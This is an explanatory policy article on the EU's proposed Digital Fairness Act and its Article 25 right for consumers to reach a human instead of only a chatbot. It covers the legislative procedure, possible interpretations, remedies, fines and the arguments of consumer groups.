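# The right to reach a human in customer service under the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

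## What the Commission proposed and how the idea arose

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a regulation on unfair commercial practices. It includes a right to a human contact person, which would let customers insist on talking to a person even if a company offers only a chatbot. The proposal is not law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments could still rewrite the right or drop it.

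That description of the right comes from Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, who welcomed it the same day in a press release by Austria's Social Democratic Party (SPÖ, 2026). She gave the example of a passenger who seeks compensation for a cancelled flight, gets stuck in an endless loop with a chatbot and eventually gives up the claim. In the German daily taz, *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (Bergt, 2026) ran under a headline that summed up the proposal as less deception and "more human service". The human-contact rule is a small part of a large law, however, and the article itself opens with a ban on manipulative design, a way to switch off addictive features, and clearer labels on influencers' advertising. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a discussion by specialists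 on the day the proposal came out, covers five central aspects of the text, but customer service is not one of them.

### Three proposals in one package

The Commission proposed the DFA, COM(2026) 1100, alongside two other laws. The first, COM(2026) 1110, is a directive to simplify consumer rules. It would amend the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive (the EU's rules on cookies and the confidentiality of electronic communications), and reduce the information that businesses must give customers. The second, COM(2026) 1120, is a new version of the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, which governs how national consumer authorities work together across borders.

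According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the DFA repeals the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 and re-enacts its substance as a regulation. It also adds a chapter of nearly twenty new and fairly specific obligations.

The change of legal form has practical consequences. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve, and each of the 27 writes its own law to do so. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, everywhere in the EU. If the human-contact rule passed as part of a regulation, customers in Lisbon and Tallinn could invoke the same article from the same day, without waiting for their national parliaments to act. They would still depend on national courts and authorities to interpret it in the same way.

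The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives two reasons for switching from a directive to a regulation: national versions of the old directive have diverged, and central enforcement of consumer law legally requires a regulation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers the second reason more important, because the Commission can only enforce provisions that apply directly.

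Until now, when a company broke consumer law in several countries, national authorities enforced the law and the Commission only coordinated their work. Under the new CPC Regulation, the Commission could take over the largest cases itself. According to *Mit dem Digital Fairness Act macht sich Brüssel zur europäischen Verbraucherpolizei* (2026), a press release in which Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ) attacks the plan as the making of a European consumer police, the infringement would have to affect at least two thirds of the member states, which together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. An airline or marketplace that operates across the continent could meet that threshold, but customers of a regional energy supplier with a bad chatbot would still have to turn to their national authority.

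The available estimates cover the measures as a whole, so they can't be used to work out the benefits or costs of a right to reach a human. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's impact assessment, which estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. Grossmann put the annual cost of unfair online practices at almost €8 billion. The higher figure includes the value of lost time, which may explain part of the gap. Lost time is also much of what people complain about when they can't get past a chatbot. The FPÖ reports that the Commission estimates running costs for companies at up to €1.2 billion a year.

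### Traders, two directives and three kinds of software

EU consumer law places duties on the "trader", which means anyone who deals with consumers in the course of a business or profession. Airlines, self-employed plumbers and influencers who advertise for money are all traders, but someone selling an old bicycle to a neighbour is not. Freshfields' *Navigating the EU's Digital Fairness Act* points out that the DFA would cover [every trader that targets consumers in the EU](), wherever that trader has its seat. The UCPD already works this way. The new act would also cover offline business, which is why Sibony and colleagues call its title a misnomer.

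The UCPD is the general safety net, prohibiting misleading and aggressive practices before and during a purchase, and also afterwards, when people usually need customer service. It combines a general clause against unfairness with a blacklist of practices that traders may never use. However, the directive dates from 2005, and the Commission concedes in its memorandum that it predates subscription-based digital services, personalisation and in-app purchases.

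The Consumer Rights Directive (CRD) of 2011 is narrower. It lists what a trader must tell a consumer before a contract and gives the consumer a period to withdraw from many contracts made at a distance. Together with the older eCommerce Directive, it also requires traders to offer conventional means of contact such as a postal address, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. These duties may not guarantee that a consumer can reach a person.

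Chatbots vary considerably in what they can do. A scripted chatbot follows a tree of prewritten questions and answers. It shows buttons or looks for keywords and returns a prepared reply, so a passenger whose case the script doesn't cover keeps getting the same options. A chatbot built on a language model, which is software that has learned to write from large amounts of text, takes questions in ordinary words and composes a new answer each time. It can handle cases nobody foresaw, but it can also describe a refund policy that the airline doesn't have.

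Both of these only answer. An AI agent takes actions: with access to the company's booking and payment systems, it can issue the refund, cancel the subscription or conclude a new contract. The difference bears on what a right to a human is for. A customer stuck in a script needs a person because the software can't do anything, whereas a customer whose claim an AI agent has just rejected needs a person who has the authority to overrule it. (The DFA also has rules on AI agents that act on behalf of consumers, for instance by shopping for them. Those agents work for the customer, and the human-contact rule is about the software that works for the company.)

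Companies call it a "handover" when an automated system transfers a customer to a member of staff. They also track a "deflection rate", the share of customer contacts that never reach staff. A contact counts towards this rate whether the software solves the problem or the customer gives up, so the airline's figure would improve when Grossmann's passenger drops a valid claim out of exasperation.

### From the Fitness Check to the proposal

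The original political requests behind the proposal did not include customer service. According to the European Commission's summary, the mandate its president gave the incoming consumer commissioner in September 2024 covered manipulative interfaces ("dark patterns"), influencer marketing, addictive design and online profiling. According to the same summary, the European Parliament's resolutions asked for action on those subjects and on targeted advertising, loot boxes and in-game currencies.

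The issue of human contact entered the discussion through the Fitness Check, the Commission's evaluation of online consumer law, published on 3 October 2024. It examined the UCPD, the CRD and the 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive from 2017 to 2023 and concluded that, overall, all three remain necessary but leave gaps. *Digital Fairness Act*, a summary by the European Parliament's research service, is more critical, stating that the directives have only partially achieved their aims and that weak enforcement and legal uncertainty undermine them.

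Inside Privacy reports that one of the gaps the Fitness Check found is that consumers have no cross-sector right to demand human contact when a business uses an AI chatbot to deal with them. Narrower rules do exist, and Wilson reported on one separate set in July 2026 in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*.

According to the law firm Freshfields, 44% of consumers in the survey accompanying the Fitness Check said they had struggled to resolve an issue with a company because they could reach only automated chatbots, not a human. In the same survey, 64% were concerned about businesses using AI chatbots.

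Freshfields recommends caution with the survey results, because the questions ask for subjective impressions and the quality of the data is often limited. The firm advises companies that the act would bind, but its caution is fair, especially for the 64%, which measures a worry. The 44% covers people who said they had actually struggled, though each of them decided what counted as struggling. It is a share of consumers, not of chatbot conversations, so someone with one bad experience among many good ones counts in full. The figure is also dated, since anyone who answered before October 2024 was describing the chatbots of that time, mostly scripts and early language models, and not the agents that companies can deploy now. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the problem was common, but poor evidence of how common it is at the end of 2026.

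The Commission then held a public consultation from July to 24 October 2025. Its list of topics, reproduced by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), placed the use of chatbots for customer service among problems with digital contracts, alongside subscriptions that are hard to cancel and free trials that turn into paid ones. These problems are related because people who want to cancel a subscription or make a claim under a contract often end up arguing with a chatbot, and being unable to reach the company can stop them from cancelling just as effectively as a hidden cancel button.

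Most respondents to the consultation supported legislation in general. Europe.Table's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025) described support for binding rules as broad, particularly on dark patterns and addictive design. According to the Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*, the Commission told Parliament's consumer committee on 26 January 2026 that 70% of respondents supported binding EU intervention. The areas it named were dark patterns, addictive features, unfair personalisation, influencer marketing and other problematic tactics in digital products.

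The 70% is weak evidence of support for a right to reach a human, because customer service is not among the named areas and people who choose to answer a consultation are a poor sample of the public. The European Parliament summary also records disagreement among respondents. Consumer organisations wanted tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for any. The Fitness Check survey, despite its weaknesses, remains the better evidence on human contact.

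Meanwhile the Commission had committed itself to a law. It announced the DFA in its work programme for 2026 and in the 2030 Consumer Agenda, the consumer policy strategy it adopted on 19 November 2025. In February 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, endorsed "the need to address existing regulatory gaps" in its conclusions on the agenda, but it did not endorse any particular rule. When the Commission was still planning to publish the proposal in the third quarter of 2026, Inside Privacy thought it unclear whether and how the Commission would close the gap on human contact. Publication then slipped to the fourth quarter. The memorandum's list of subjects starts with dark patterns and influencers and ends with "fairness in contracts".

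### Procedure and timetable

The file number is 2026/0356 (COD), where COD denotes the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council have equal power. Each drafts its own amendments to the Commission's text. Negotiators from both institutions then meet, with the Commission present, to agree on a single version, which becomes law only if both institutions adopt it. Adoption requires a majority of votes in the Parliament and, in the Council, normally the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population.

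The Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) has handled the subject so far and discussed the act on 9 November 2026, two days before publication. Each political group appoints a negotiator, and one of them, the rapporteur, drafts the Parliament's position and leads the talks with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Kim van Sparrentak will negotiate for the Greens.

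Van Sparrentak first objected to the rule on addictive features, which users would have to switch off themselves. She warned that the rule would become another cookie banner. Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, questioned the idea that only some consumers are vulnerable online. Elisabeth Dieringer, who sits on the committee for the Freedom Party, has said she will firmly resist the Commission's new powers. All three disputes are about bigger issues than customer service. That may help the human-contact rule pass with little attention, or it may make the rule an easy concession late in the negotiations.

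The proposal sets only one interval, with the rules applying 12 months after the act enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls that short for a law that would require companies to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet. The length of the negotiations is a guess, but the UCPD, which the DFA would replace, offers a precedent. It took almost 23 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, the DFA would pass around October 2028, some months before the 2029 European elections, and consumers could rely on it from late 2029. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed within a year, which would be quick for a file this size, consumers could not rely on it until late 2028.

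## What the proposal says about reaching a person

The human-contact rule is Article 25 of the Digital Fairness Act. Markus (2026), in *Was bringt der EU-Digital-Fairness-Act?*, a guide for website and shop owners from the German hosting company goneo, writes that customers should have a way to reach a real person in support when automated channels such as chatbots or FAQ pages do not help. A chatbot that gives customers no way to reach a member of staff would no longer be acceptable.

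Markus paraphrases the article without quoting it. In a rule this short, one qualifying word such as "reasonable" could change what companies owe their customers, so the interpretations below depend on the exact wording.

### Where the rule sits in the act

Markus groups Article 25 with the rules on cancelling a contract and withdrawing from it, which call for a clearly visible button. The articles just before that group deal with subscriptions and free trials. This placement fits the Commission's heading, "fairness in contracts", and suggests that the drafters had in mind a customer who is already bound by a contract and can't get the company to respond.

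The rule on reaching a human is in Article 25, not on the act's blacklist. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10(3) would let the Commission add manipulative designs to a new part of the blacklist by delegated act, without a full new legislative procedure. The Commission might one day use that power against a particular design that hides how to reach a human, but it could not use it to rewrite Article 25.

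Article 25 almost certainly belongs to Chapter III, the new chapter on digital fairness. The blog counts nearly twenty new obligations in that chapter, and the new subjects that Markus lists run from Article 10 to Article 28, which makes nineteen articles with the human-contact rule among them. The chapter matters because a breach of any Chapter III duty has special legal consequences. (Two other provisions with the same numbers are easy to confuse with these. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is about manipulative design, and Chapter III of the proposed CPC Regulation is about the Commission's enforcement powers.)

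### Which companies and which systems

The act would apply to all sales to consumers, online and offline. According to Markus, a company's size would mainly affect the sanctions and how authorities enforce the law, not the basic principle. He is describing the act as a whole, but if this also holds for Article 25, a web shop with one employee would have the same duty as an airline.

The duty would be a light burden for many small firms, because the owner already answers the email. It would be a heavier burden for a small firm that has bought an automated support service because it has nobody to answer. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE nine months before the proposal, advised that a right to a human should not overburden start-ups and small firms, and suggested limiting the right to contracts above a certain value.

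Markus's summary contains no such threshold. One would be awkward for the case Grossmann chose to illustrate the right. A €40 plane ticket is a small contract, but a passenger whose flight is cancelled can be entitled to several times that sum in compensation. Parliament or the Council could still add a threshold, and would then have to decide whether to base it on the contract price or the size of the claim.

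According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal would keep the UCPD's existing derogations for financial services, immovable property, doorstep selling and commercial excursions. Under the UCPD, the derogation for financial services and property lets member states impose stricter rules than the directive does, rather than exempting those sectors. If it worked the same way for Article 25, a bank would still have to offer a route to a person, and its home country could set stricter requirements.

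Outside those fields, Article 25 might prevent member states from setting stricter rules. The European Commission calls the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) a "maximum harmonisation instrument", which means member states may not go beyond it in the area it covers. If the same applied to Article 25, a country might not be able to add its own maximum waiting time, and national laws that already set response times could be challenged in court. Customers in those countries could then have a weaker right than they have now. The negotiators could prevent this by adding a sentence that leaves stricter national rules on customer service in place.

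Markus names chatbots and FAQ pages as examples of the systems concerned. An FAQ page involves no AI, so the rule would address the lack of a person, whatever software the company uses. On this description, it would also cover scripted bots, language models, AI agents and probably telephone menus. Reynaud (2026), in *Service client en ligne*, describes the guarantee more narrowly, as one for online customer service. If the article applied only online, it might not cover a telephone line that ends in a recorded message.

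A rule is technologically neutral when it doesn't depend on a particular technique. Sibony and colleagues name technological neutrality as one aspect of the proposal that still needs careful study. A duty that depends on whether customers can get past an automated channel would continue to work as technology changes, while one that depends on a definition of "chatbot" would invite arguments over whether an agent that issues refunds is still a chatbot.

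### When the customer could insist

Descriptions of the right differ on what would trigger it. In Grossmann's version, customers could simply insist on a person, while in Markus's they could turn to one if the automated channel did not help.

A right on demand lets customers reach a person by asking, while a fallback requires them to try the software first and somebody to decide that it has failed. If the customer decides, the two versions are nearly the same, since anyone can type "this isn't helping". If the company decides, it could treat every answered question as help, and it already counts customers who give up as successes when it calculates its deflection rate.

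Four situations show how much depends on the word "help":

- The chatbot doesn't understand the question and keeps offering the same menu. It has plainly not helped, and the customer should get a person.
- The chatbot promises a refund that never arrives. It seemed to help at the time, so the right would have to revive when the customer comes back.
- The chatbot gives a wrong answer, for instance that no refund is due. The customer may believe it and never ask for anyone.
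- The chatbot understands the claim and rejects it. The company will argue that a clear answer is help, even if the customer dislikes it.

The last situation matters most for AI agents. If a rejection counts as help, Article 25 would guarantee access to a person when the software fails, but not human review of the decisions it makes when it works. If a rejection doesn't count as help, every dissatisfied customer could ask a person for a second opinion, which would be much more valuable to consumers and much more expensive for companies. Courts could read the sentence, as Markus gives it, either way.

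It is also unclear whether people who have not bought anything could use the right. The UCPD, whose substance the DFA carries over, also applies before a purchase. But the rule sits among the provisions on cancellation and withdrawal, which suggests that it is meant for people who already have a contract. The European Commission adds that the act covers fairness in contracts only "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C [business-to-consumer] commercial practices". The rule may therefore not cover a traveller who wants to know before booking whether a wheelchair fits in the hold. It may also not cover someone billed for a subscription that they say they never took out, unless a disputed contract counts as a contract for this purpose.

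### What the company would have to provide

Taken literally, "a way to a real person" could mean a telephone line, a live chat, a callback form or just an email address, if an employee reads the messages. These are not equivalent for a customer who can't read well or is standing at an airport. If the article names no channel, companies will tend to choose the cheapest.

Markus's summary has no deadline either. If the law sets none, a company could technically comply by offering a two-hour queue or answering emails after three weeks. An authority could argue that a route nobody can use in time isn't open, but it would have to do so case by case, and 27 authorities may set different limits. Opening hours raise the same difficulty because staff, unlike chatbots, are usually unavailable at midnight. A right to reach a person immediately would therefore be far more expensive than a right to reach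 one the next working day.

The Consumer Rights Directive already stops traders from charging more than the basic telephone rate for calls about an existing contract. It does not clearly prevent a company from reserving human support for customers who pay for a premium membership. Article 25 would prevent this only if it requires companies to offer human support to everyone on the same terms.

The person's powers matter even more than the channel. An employee who can only repeat the chatbot's answer would be a human contact in the plainest sense, but could not help a customer whose claim the software has wrongly rejected. A duty to provide someone who can review the file and change the outcome would require companies to train staff and give them that authority. There is no such duty in Markus's summary. Courts could read one into the article based on the purpose of giving customers access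 to a person, though a company would reasonably object that lawmakers could have written in a requirement for human review if they wanted one.

Article 10 of the same act would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, and would apply to every trader with an online interface. A company that puts its telephone number behind seven screens, or shows a "talk to an agent" button that starts another chatbot, could technically argue that it complies with Article 25, but it would still face Article 10's prohibition. Article 10 would do little about human agents who are slow or lack the power to help, because those problems are not matters of interface design.

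Authorities and national courts would be the first to settle whatever the article leaves open. National courts can refer questions of interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer then applies in every member state, but this usually takes more than a year. The Commission could also publish guidance, as it did for the UCPD in 2021. That guidance did not bind courts, and the blog reports that the DFA would turn it into binding rules. Adding a few words to Article 25 during the negotiations would clarify it sooner.

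### What a consumer could do about a breach

Article 25 would give consumers a right to contact a person, but not to a particular outcome, so that person could consider their request and still refuse it. The article is written as a duty on the trader, but consumers could rely on it themselves, because a regulation can create obligations between private parties that national courts must enforce.

Article 5(4)(c) would make such a case much easier to win. Under the general clause of the UCPD, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Both points can be hard to prove. A claimant would have to show, for example, that a chatbot with no route to a person leads average customers to abandon claims they would otherwise pursue. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the new provision makes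 any breach of a Chapter III duty unfair in itself. Assuming Article 25 belongs to Chapter III, the claimant would only have to prove that the company failed to offer a route to a person when it should have.

Consumers could then seek the remedies for unfair practices. Since 2022 the UCPD has required member states to give consumers harmed by such practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The European Commission writes that the DFA keeps the directive's substance and level of protection, so these remedies should continue in some form.

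These remedies would often be worth little to one person with one complaint. A customer who spent three hours with a chatbot has lost time, for which many courts award little or nothing. Someone who gave up a valid claim has lost money, but can usually still sue for the original sum, which is simpler than proving that talking to an employee would have recovered it. Ending the contract is the more useful remedy when it is still running, as with a gym membership or a mobile phone plan.

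Collective action would probably do more. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions lets qualified consumer organisations seek court orders and redress for infringements of listed laws, including the UCPD. Under the Commission's proposal, references to the UCPD in other EU laws would count as references to the new regulation, so a consumer organisation could also go to court over Article 25. It could seek an order requiring the airline to give customers a way to reach its staff, which would help every customer without anyone having to calculate the value of their lost time. In Germany, competitors can also sue under the national law against unfair competition, which implements the UCPD. A company that pays for a call centre may have good reason to sue a rival that has closed its own.

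Evidence would still be a practical problem, because the company holds the chat logs and the customer has screenshots at best. Markus warns businesses that the burden of proof will matter when authorities examine them, and that those with orderly processes and records will be better placed. For Article 25, that would mean recording when customers asked for a person and what happened next.

### The fines, with an example

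Authorities could impose fines whether or not any consumer sued. When national authorities act together in a cross-border case under the CPC Regulation, each country's law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. When the Commission handles the case itself, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, these rules are in Article 35, and the Commission's power to act is in Article 30(4).

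Suppose an airline has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and runs a chatbot that gives customers no way to reach staff. It earns €300 million a year in Austria, €900 million in Germany and €300 million in Italy. The first row of the table covers a case in those three countries. In the next two rows, the practice extends to 20 member states where the airline earns €7 billion. The Commission could then take up the case if enough of the EU's population lives in those states.

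| Who acts | Turnover that counts | Rate | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities, three countries | €1.5 billion | at least 4% | at least €60 million |
| National authorities, 20 countries | €7 billion | at least 4% | at least €280 million |
| The Commission, same 20 countries | €10 billion | up to 6% | up to €600 million |

The Commission's maximum fine is more than twice the lowest maximum a member state could set for the same conduct, partly because the rate is higher and partly because the airline's sales outside the EU also count. Member states could allow higher fines. The sum in every row is the most an authority could impose. A real fine for poor customer service would probably be much smaller, and none of the money would go to the passengers.

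For a small shop with €500,000 of turnover in two countries, the maximum fine in a joint case would have to be at least €20,000. If the shop couldn't produce turnover figures, the maximum would have to be at least €2 million. A company that sells in only one country would normally not be part of a cross-border case, and that country's penalties would apply.

Under Article 40, the act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Markus considers 2029 realistic, which agrees with an estimate based on how long the UCPD took. Until then, companies could keep a chatbot as the only form of live support, so far as today's rules allow it. The act would govern how companies treat their customers from the date it applies, so a passenger whose flight was cancelled a month earlier could probably invoke it for later contacts.

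### A cancelled flight

For example, a passenger pays an airline €180 for a flight from Vienna to Lisbon. The airline cancels the flight the evening before, and its website offers her only a chatbot. Her claim to the money comes from Regulation 261/2004, the EU's law on air passenger rights, not from the DFA. The regulation lets her choose between a refund and another flight and, in many cases, also entitles her to fixed compensation.

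A customer asks an airline's chatbot for a refund, and it offers her a voucher. If Article 25 created a right to reach a person on demand, she could ask for an employee then, or could have done so before typing anything else. If the article applies only when the automated channel fails, the airline can say that she has had an answer. If she refuses the voucher, asks for a refund again and gets the same offer, the automated channel has failed on almost any reading, and the airline would have to show her a way to reach a person.

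Suppose the airline gives the passenger an email address. She writes to it, and an employee approves her refund the next morning. The rule has then worked as Grossmann wants, and she did not need to know any law.

The employee might instead reply that only vouchers are available. The airline would then have met its duty under Article 25, at least if the article doesn't require the employee to have special authority, but it would still owe her €180 under Regulation 261/2004. She could take that claim to the national body for air passenger rights, an arbitration service or a small claims court. Article 25 would have given her an earlier and clearer refusal, which she could use as evidence.

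If no one replies, the airline has broken two rules, one on refunds and one on human contact. The passenger would sue for the refund, but a consumer organisation or authority would be better placed to act on the missing contact, because thousands of other passengers have the same problem. The new CPC proposal would also bring enforcement of the two rules closer together. Its title, as the European Commission cites it, lists Regulation 261/2004 among the laws it would amend, along with the passenger rules for rail, sea and bus travel.

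The case is harder if the chatbot tells her that she isn't entitled to a refund and she believes it. She would not ask for a person, so Article 25 might never apply. The ban on misleading practices, which the DFA takes over from the UCPD, would then be the better basis for a complaint. Her circumstances could matter too. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 5(3) rewords the test for vulnerable consumers to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A parent stranded overnight with small children might meet that test, while someone who claims from home a week later probably wouldn't.

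Finally, she may have booked through a travel portal. The portal and the airline are both traders, and each may have a chatbot that refers her to the other. Article 25 would seem to require both to let her reach a person, but it would not clearly require either to provide someone who can pay her.

### AI agents that shop for consumers

The next article, Article 26, contains the act's rules on AI agents that work for the customer. Markus describes its subject as AI agents in shopping. Readers could easily take the headline of Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) to mean customer-service bots.

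If the passenger had told an AI assistant to find and book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, Article 26 would be the relevant article for that purchase. Article 25 would matter only later, when she needs help from the airline and has to deal with its software. An AI agent that the airline uses to decide refunds would come under Article 25, however capable it is, because it is one of the company's automated channels.

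The two could meet if the passenger sends her assistant to claim the refund and it negotiates with the airline's software. If they reach no agreement, it is unclear whether the assistant could ask for an employee on her behalf or whether the airline could insist that she ask herself. The answer would affect companies' costs considerably. Many people give up before they reach a person because the process is tedious, but tedium wouldn't stop an assistant. If assistants could invoke the right, companies might have to staff for nearly everyone who has a complaint, not just those with the patience to pursue it.

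## The case for a right to a human

In the SPÖ press release on the day of the proposal, Elisabeth Grossmann said that a chatbot must not become the "Türsteher" (doorman or bouncer) of consumers' rights. She objects to customers having to get past a company's software to claim what the law already gives them.

Other supporters had asked for something similar before the proposal. ECC-Net (2026), a network of EU-funded centres that help consumers in disputes with traders in other countries, bases its demands on the complaints it handles. BEUC, the Brussels umbrella group for national consumer organisations, including Germany's vzbv and Portugal's DECO, has a section on a right to a human interlocutor in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025). DECO's *A Digital Market That Works for Consumers* (2025) and *Public consultation* (2025), a response to the Commission from the Consumer Ombudsman,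 who supervises consumer law in Finland, focus more on decisions that software makes about people. Together they offer four arguments, each of which depends on different facts.

### Rights need someone to honour them

Many consumer rights are useless until the trader acts. Suppose a washing machine breaks down 14 months after purchase. In the EU, the seller is normally liable for defects that appear within two years, and the buyer can ask for a repair or a replacement. But somebody at the shop has to accept the claim and send a technician. If the shop offers only a chatbot that suggests cleaning the filter and then links to an FAQ page, the buyer can't get the repair she is entitled to without suing, and few people would sue over a washing machine.

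Supporters conclude that having a consumer right includes being able to reach a person. ECC-Net calls this a "procedural right", one that makes other rights usable but gives the customer no money. It reports a growing number of cases in which consumers face barriers to contacting a trader or platform, particularly for digital services and online marketplaces. The Finnish Consumer Ombudsman argues that fairness includes being able to contest a decision and to contact whoever is accountable for it. Even Freshfields, which advises companies, notes that chatbots may affect how consumers exercise their rights if they can't contact a human.

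Marketplaces make this harder. ECC-Net describes customers who have to deal with both the platform and the seller while each passes responsibility to the other. Being able to reach an employee at each company would not end that, so ECC-Net also wants clearer rules on when platforms are liable. Companies based outside the EU would have to name a representative inside it whom consumers can contact.

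The argument works best for rights that require the trader to judge something. A customer who withdraws from an online purchase within 14 days only has to tell the trader, and can do that as well with a working button as through an employee. ECC-Net and BEUC also want subscriptions to be easy to cancel. ECC-Net would allow no more than two or three clicks, and cites the buttons that Germany and France already require. But when a refund is disputed or a parcel never arrives, somebody has to look at the evidence.

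For those cases, the argument holds only if people lose valid claims because they can't reach a human, and would usually succeed if they could. ECC-Net's casework is good evidence that the barriers exist, but it can't show how common they are, since people contact a consumer centre only when something has gone wrong.

### What a company gains when customers give up

An airline makes money when passengers give up valid claims, as Grossmann said many do. Suppose 1,000 passengers each have a valid claim for €250. If they can talk to staff, 900 see it through, and if they have only a chatbot, 600 do. These numbers are invented, but they show how the incentive works:

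| | Staff available | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who see the claim through | 900 | 600 |
| Compensation paid | €225,000 | €150,000 |
| Cost of staff, at €6 per passenger | €6,000 | €0 |
| Total cost to the airline | €231,000 | €150,000 |

The airline saves €81,000, and only €6,000 of that is staff costs. The other €75,000 is money it owes and doesn't pay. So even if staff cost nothing, the airline would have a reason to make them hard to reach.

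Nobody at the airline has to intend this. A manager who tries two versions of the chatbot and keeps the one with the higher deflection rate may never learn that it did better because more people gave up. BEUC says of online business in general that companies control everything the customer sees and can constantly test and adjust it using data that customers don't have.

Supporters doubt that competition corrects this, even though badly treated customers can go elsewhere. People compare fares before they book, but they usually learn how an airline handles claims only after something goes wrong, and most never need to. If an airline pays for good staff, everyone can therefore see its higher fares, but few will notice the better service. Lawsuits add little incentive to improve because, as BEUC observes, consumers rarely go to court on their own over small sums.

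ECC-Net finds a similar pattern in subscriptions, where signing up is typically quick but leaving often takes many steps. A lack of technical skill probably doesn't explain the difference, since a company that can build a fast sign-up page could also build a fast exit. Grossmann said that large platforms had enough time to protect their users voluntarily but did too little, though the remark was not about customer service in particular.

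In the example, 400 passengers give up when there is only a chatbot, 300 more than when staff are available. The chatbot-only policy would lose the airline money only if those extra 300 passengers each cost it more than €270 in future profit. A loss that large is plausible for a bank whose customers stay for decades, but much less plausible for an airline that people choose by price. The argument therefore depends on how many of those who give up had a valid claim, how many of them later switch to another company, and how well customers can judge a company's service before they buy.

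The €8 billion a year that Grossmann cited doesn't settle any of this. The figure appears to come from the Fitness Check, which BEUC cites for an estimate of at least €7.9 billion a year in financial harm. That estimate covers all kinds of unfair online practices, so abandoned complaints account for at most part of it.

Companies may raise prices to cover the cost of staff. The Finnish Consumer Ombudsman concedes that new rules, especially on liability, can burden businesses, but considers the costs a necessary part of managing new risks in consumer markets. In the Ombudsman's view, whoever introduces a risk should be responsible for it. By that reasoning, an airline that saves money by replacing its staff with a chatbot should also bear the cost when the chatbot fails.

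### The customers who struggle most

The same bad chatbot stops some customers more often than others. A confident customer can often get around it by rephrasing the question, finding an address in the legal notice or complaining in public. An 85-year-old who has never used a chat window is less likely to manage that, as is someone who can't read the small text or a widow trying to close her husband's phone contract a week after his funeral.

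ECC-Net demands human support mainly on behalf of such customers. It writes that chatbots must not become barriers, particularly for vulnerable people who may struggle with complex or unresponsive systems. The Finnish Consumer Ombudsman says that children, older people and people with disabilities risk exclusion or exploitation when services become digital, and wants companies to owe vulnerable groups a higher duty of care. BEUC's open letter, *Joint call for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act* (2026), also asks in general terms for meaningful protection of older and disabled people online.

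Companies using chatbots already have to consider accessibility under the European Accessibility Act, and should avoid discriminating by age or digital literacy, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. But making a chatbot accessible only helps people operate it. The widow may be able to read everything on the screen and still find no option for a customer who has died.

BEUC rejects the distinction between vulnerable and other consumers, which a right limited to vulnerable customers would rely on. It argues that all consumers are potentially vulnerable online, and that vulnerability can be temporary or depend on the situation. Christel Schaldemose told Parliament's consumer committee much the same two days before the proposal, and Ströbele Romero reports that Jeannette Baljeu of the liberal Renew group agreed. The proposal still separates average and vulnerable consumers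 in some places.

Giving every customer the right to reach a human has the practical advantage that nobody has to prove they qualify. If only vulnerable customers could ask for a person, they would probably have to prove their vulnerability to the chatbot. A widow, for example, would have to explain her bereavement to the software before she could speak to anyone.

Automated service plausibly leaves many of these groups worse off than service by people would, but not all of them. A deaf customer may find a text chat much easier than a telephone call, and some people with severe anxiety would rather deal with software.

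### Cases the software did not foresee

Some customers have a good reason for a request but no legal right to it. Suppose a gym lets members suspend their contract if they give notice by the first of the month, and one member misses the deadline because she is in hospital with a broken leg. A scripted chatbot will quote the deadline, but an employee can see that the rule was never meant for her case and suspend the contract anyway.

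ECC-Net wants the law to establish a "human-in-the-loop" principle, an engineering term for letting a person check or overrule an automated system. It also wants human support to be "meaningful". DECO asks for human review of contracts that AI systems conclude with consumers. It also wants consumers to have a right to an understandable explanation of any automated decision, including the reasons and possible alternatives, so the gym member could find out whether anyone had considered the hospital stay.

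This argument holds only if people judge unusual cases better than software does and companies let them act on that judgement. Article 25, as Markus describes it, would not require the gym to let its staff do so.

Better technology could also weaken the argument. Old scripts could not make exceptions, but a gym could now authorise an AI agent to waive the deadline for anyone who sends a letter from a hospital. Supporters could reply that customers still need a person who is accountable for a refusal, even if that person's decisions are no better than the software's.

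### What supporters disagree about

Supporters want different things, and some of their demands are much broader than others.

| Supporter | What they ask for | Where it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Grossmann (SPÖ) | A human contact person | Customer service, with a compensation claim as her example |
| ECC-Net | A simple way to reach a person, with timely and effective support | All dealings with automated systems |
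| BEUC | A right to a human interlocutor | Listed among problems with contracts |
| DECO | Human review, and a right to refuse companies that rely only on AI | AI contracts and essential decisions |
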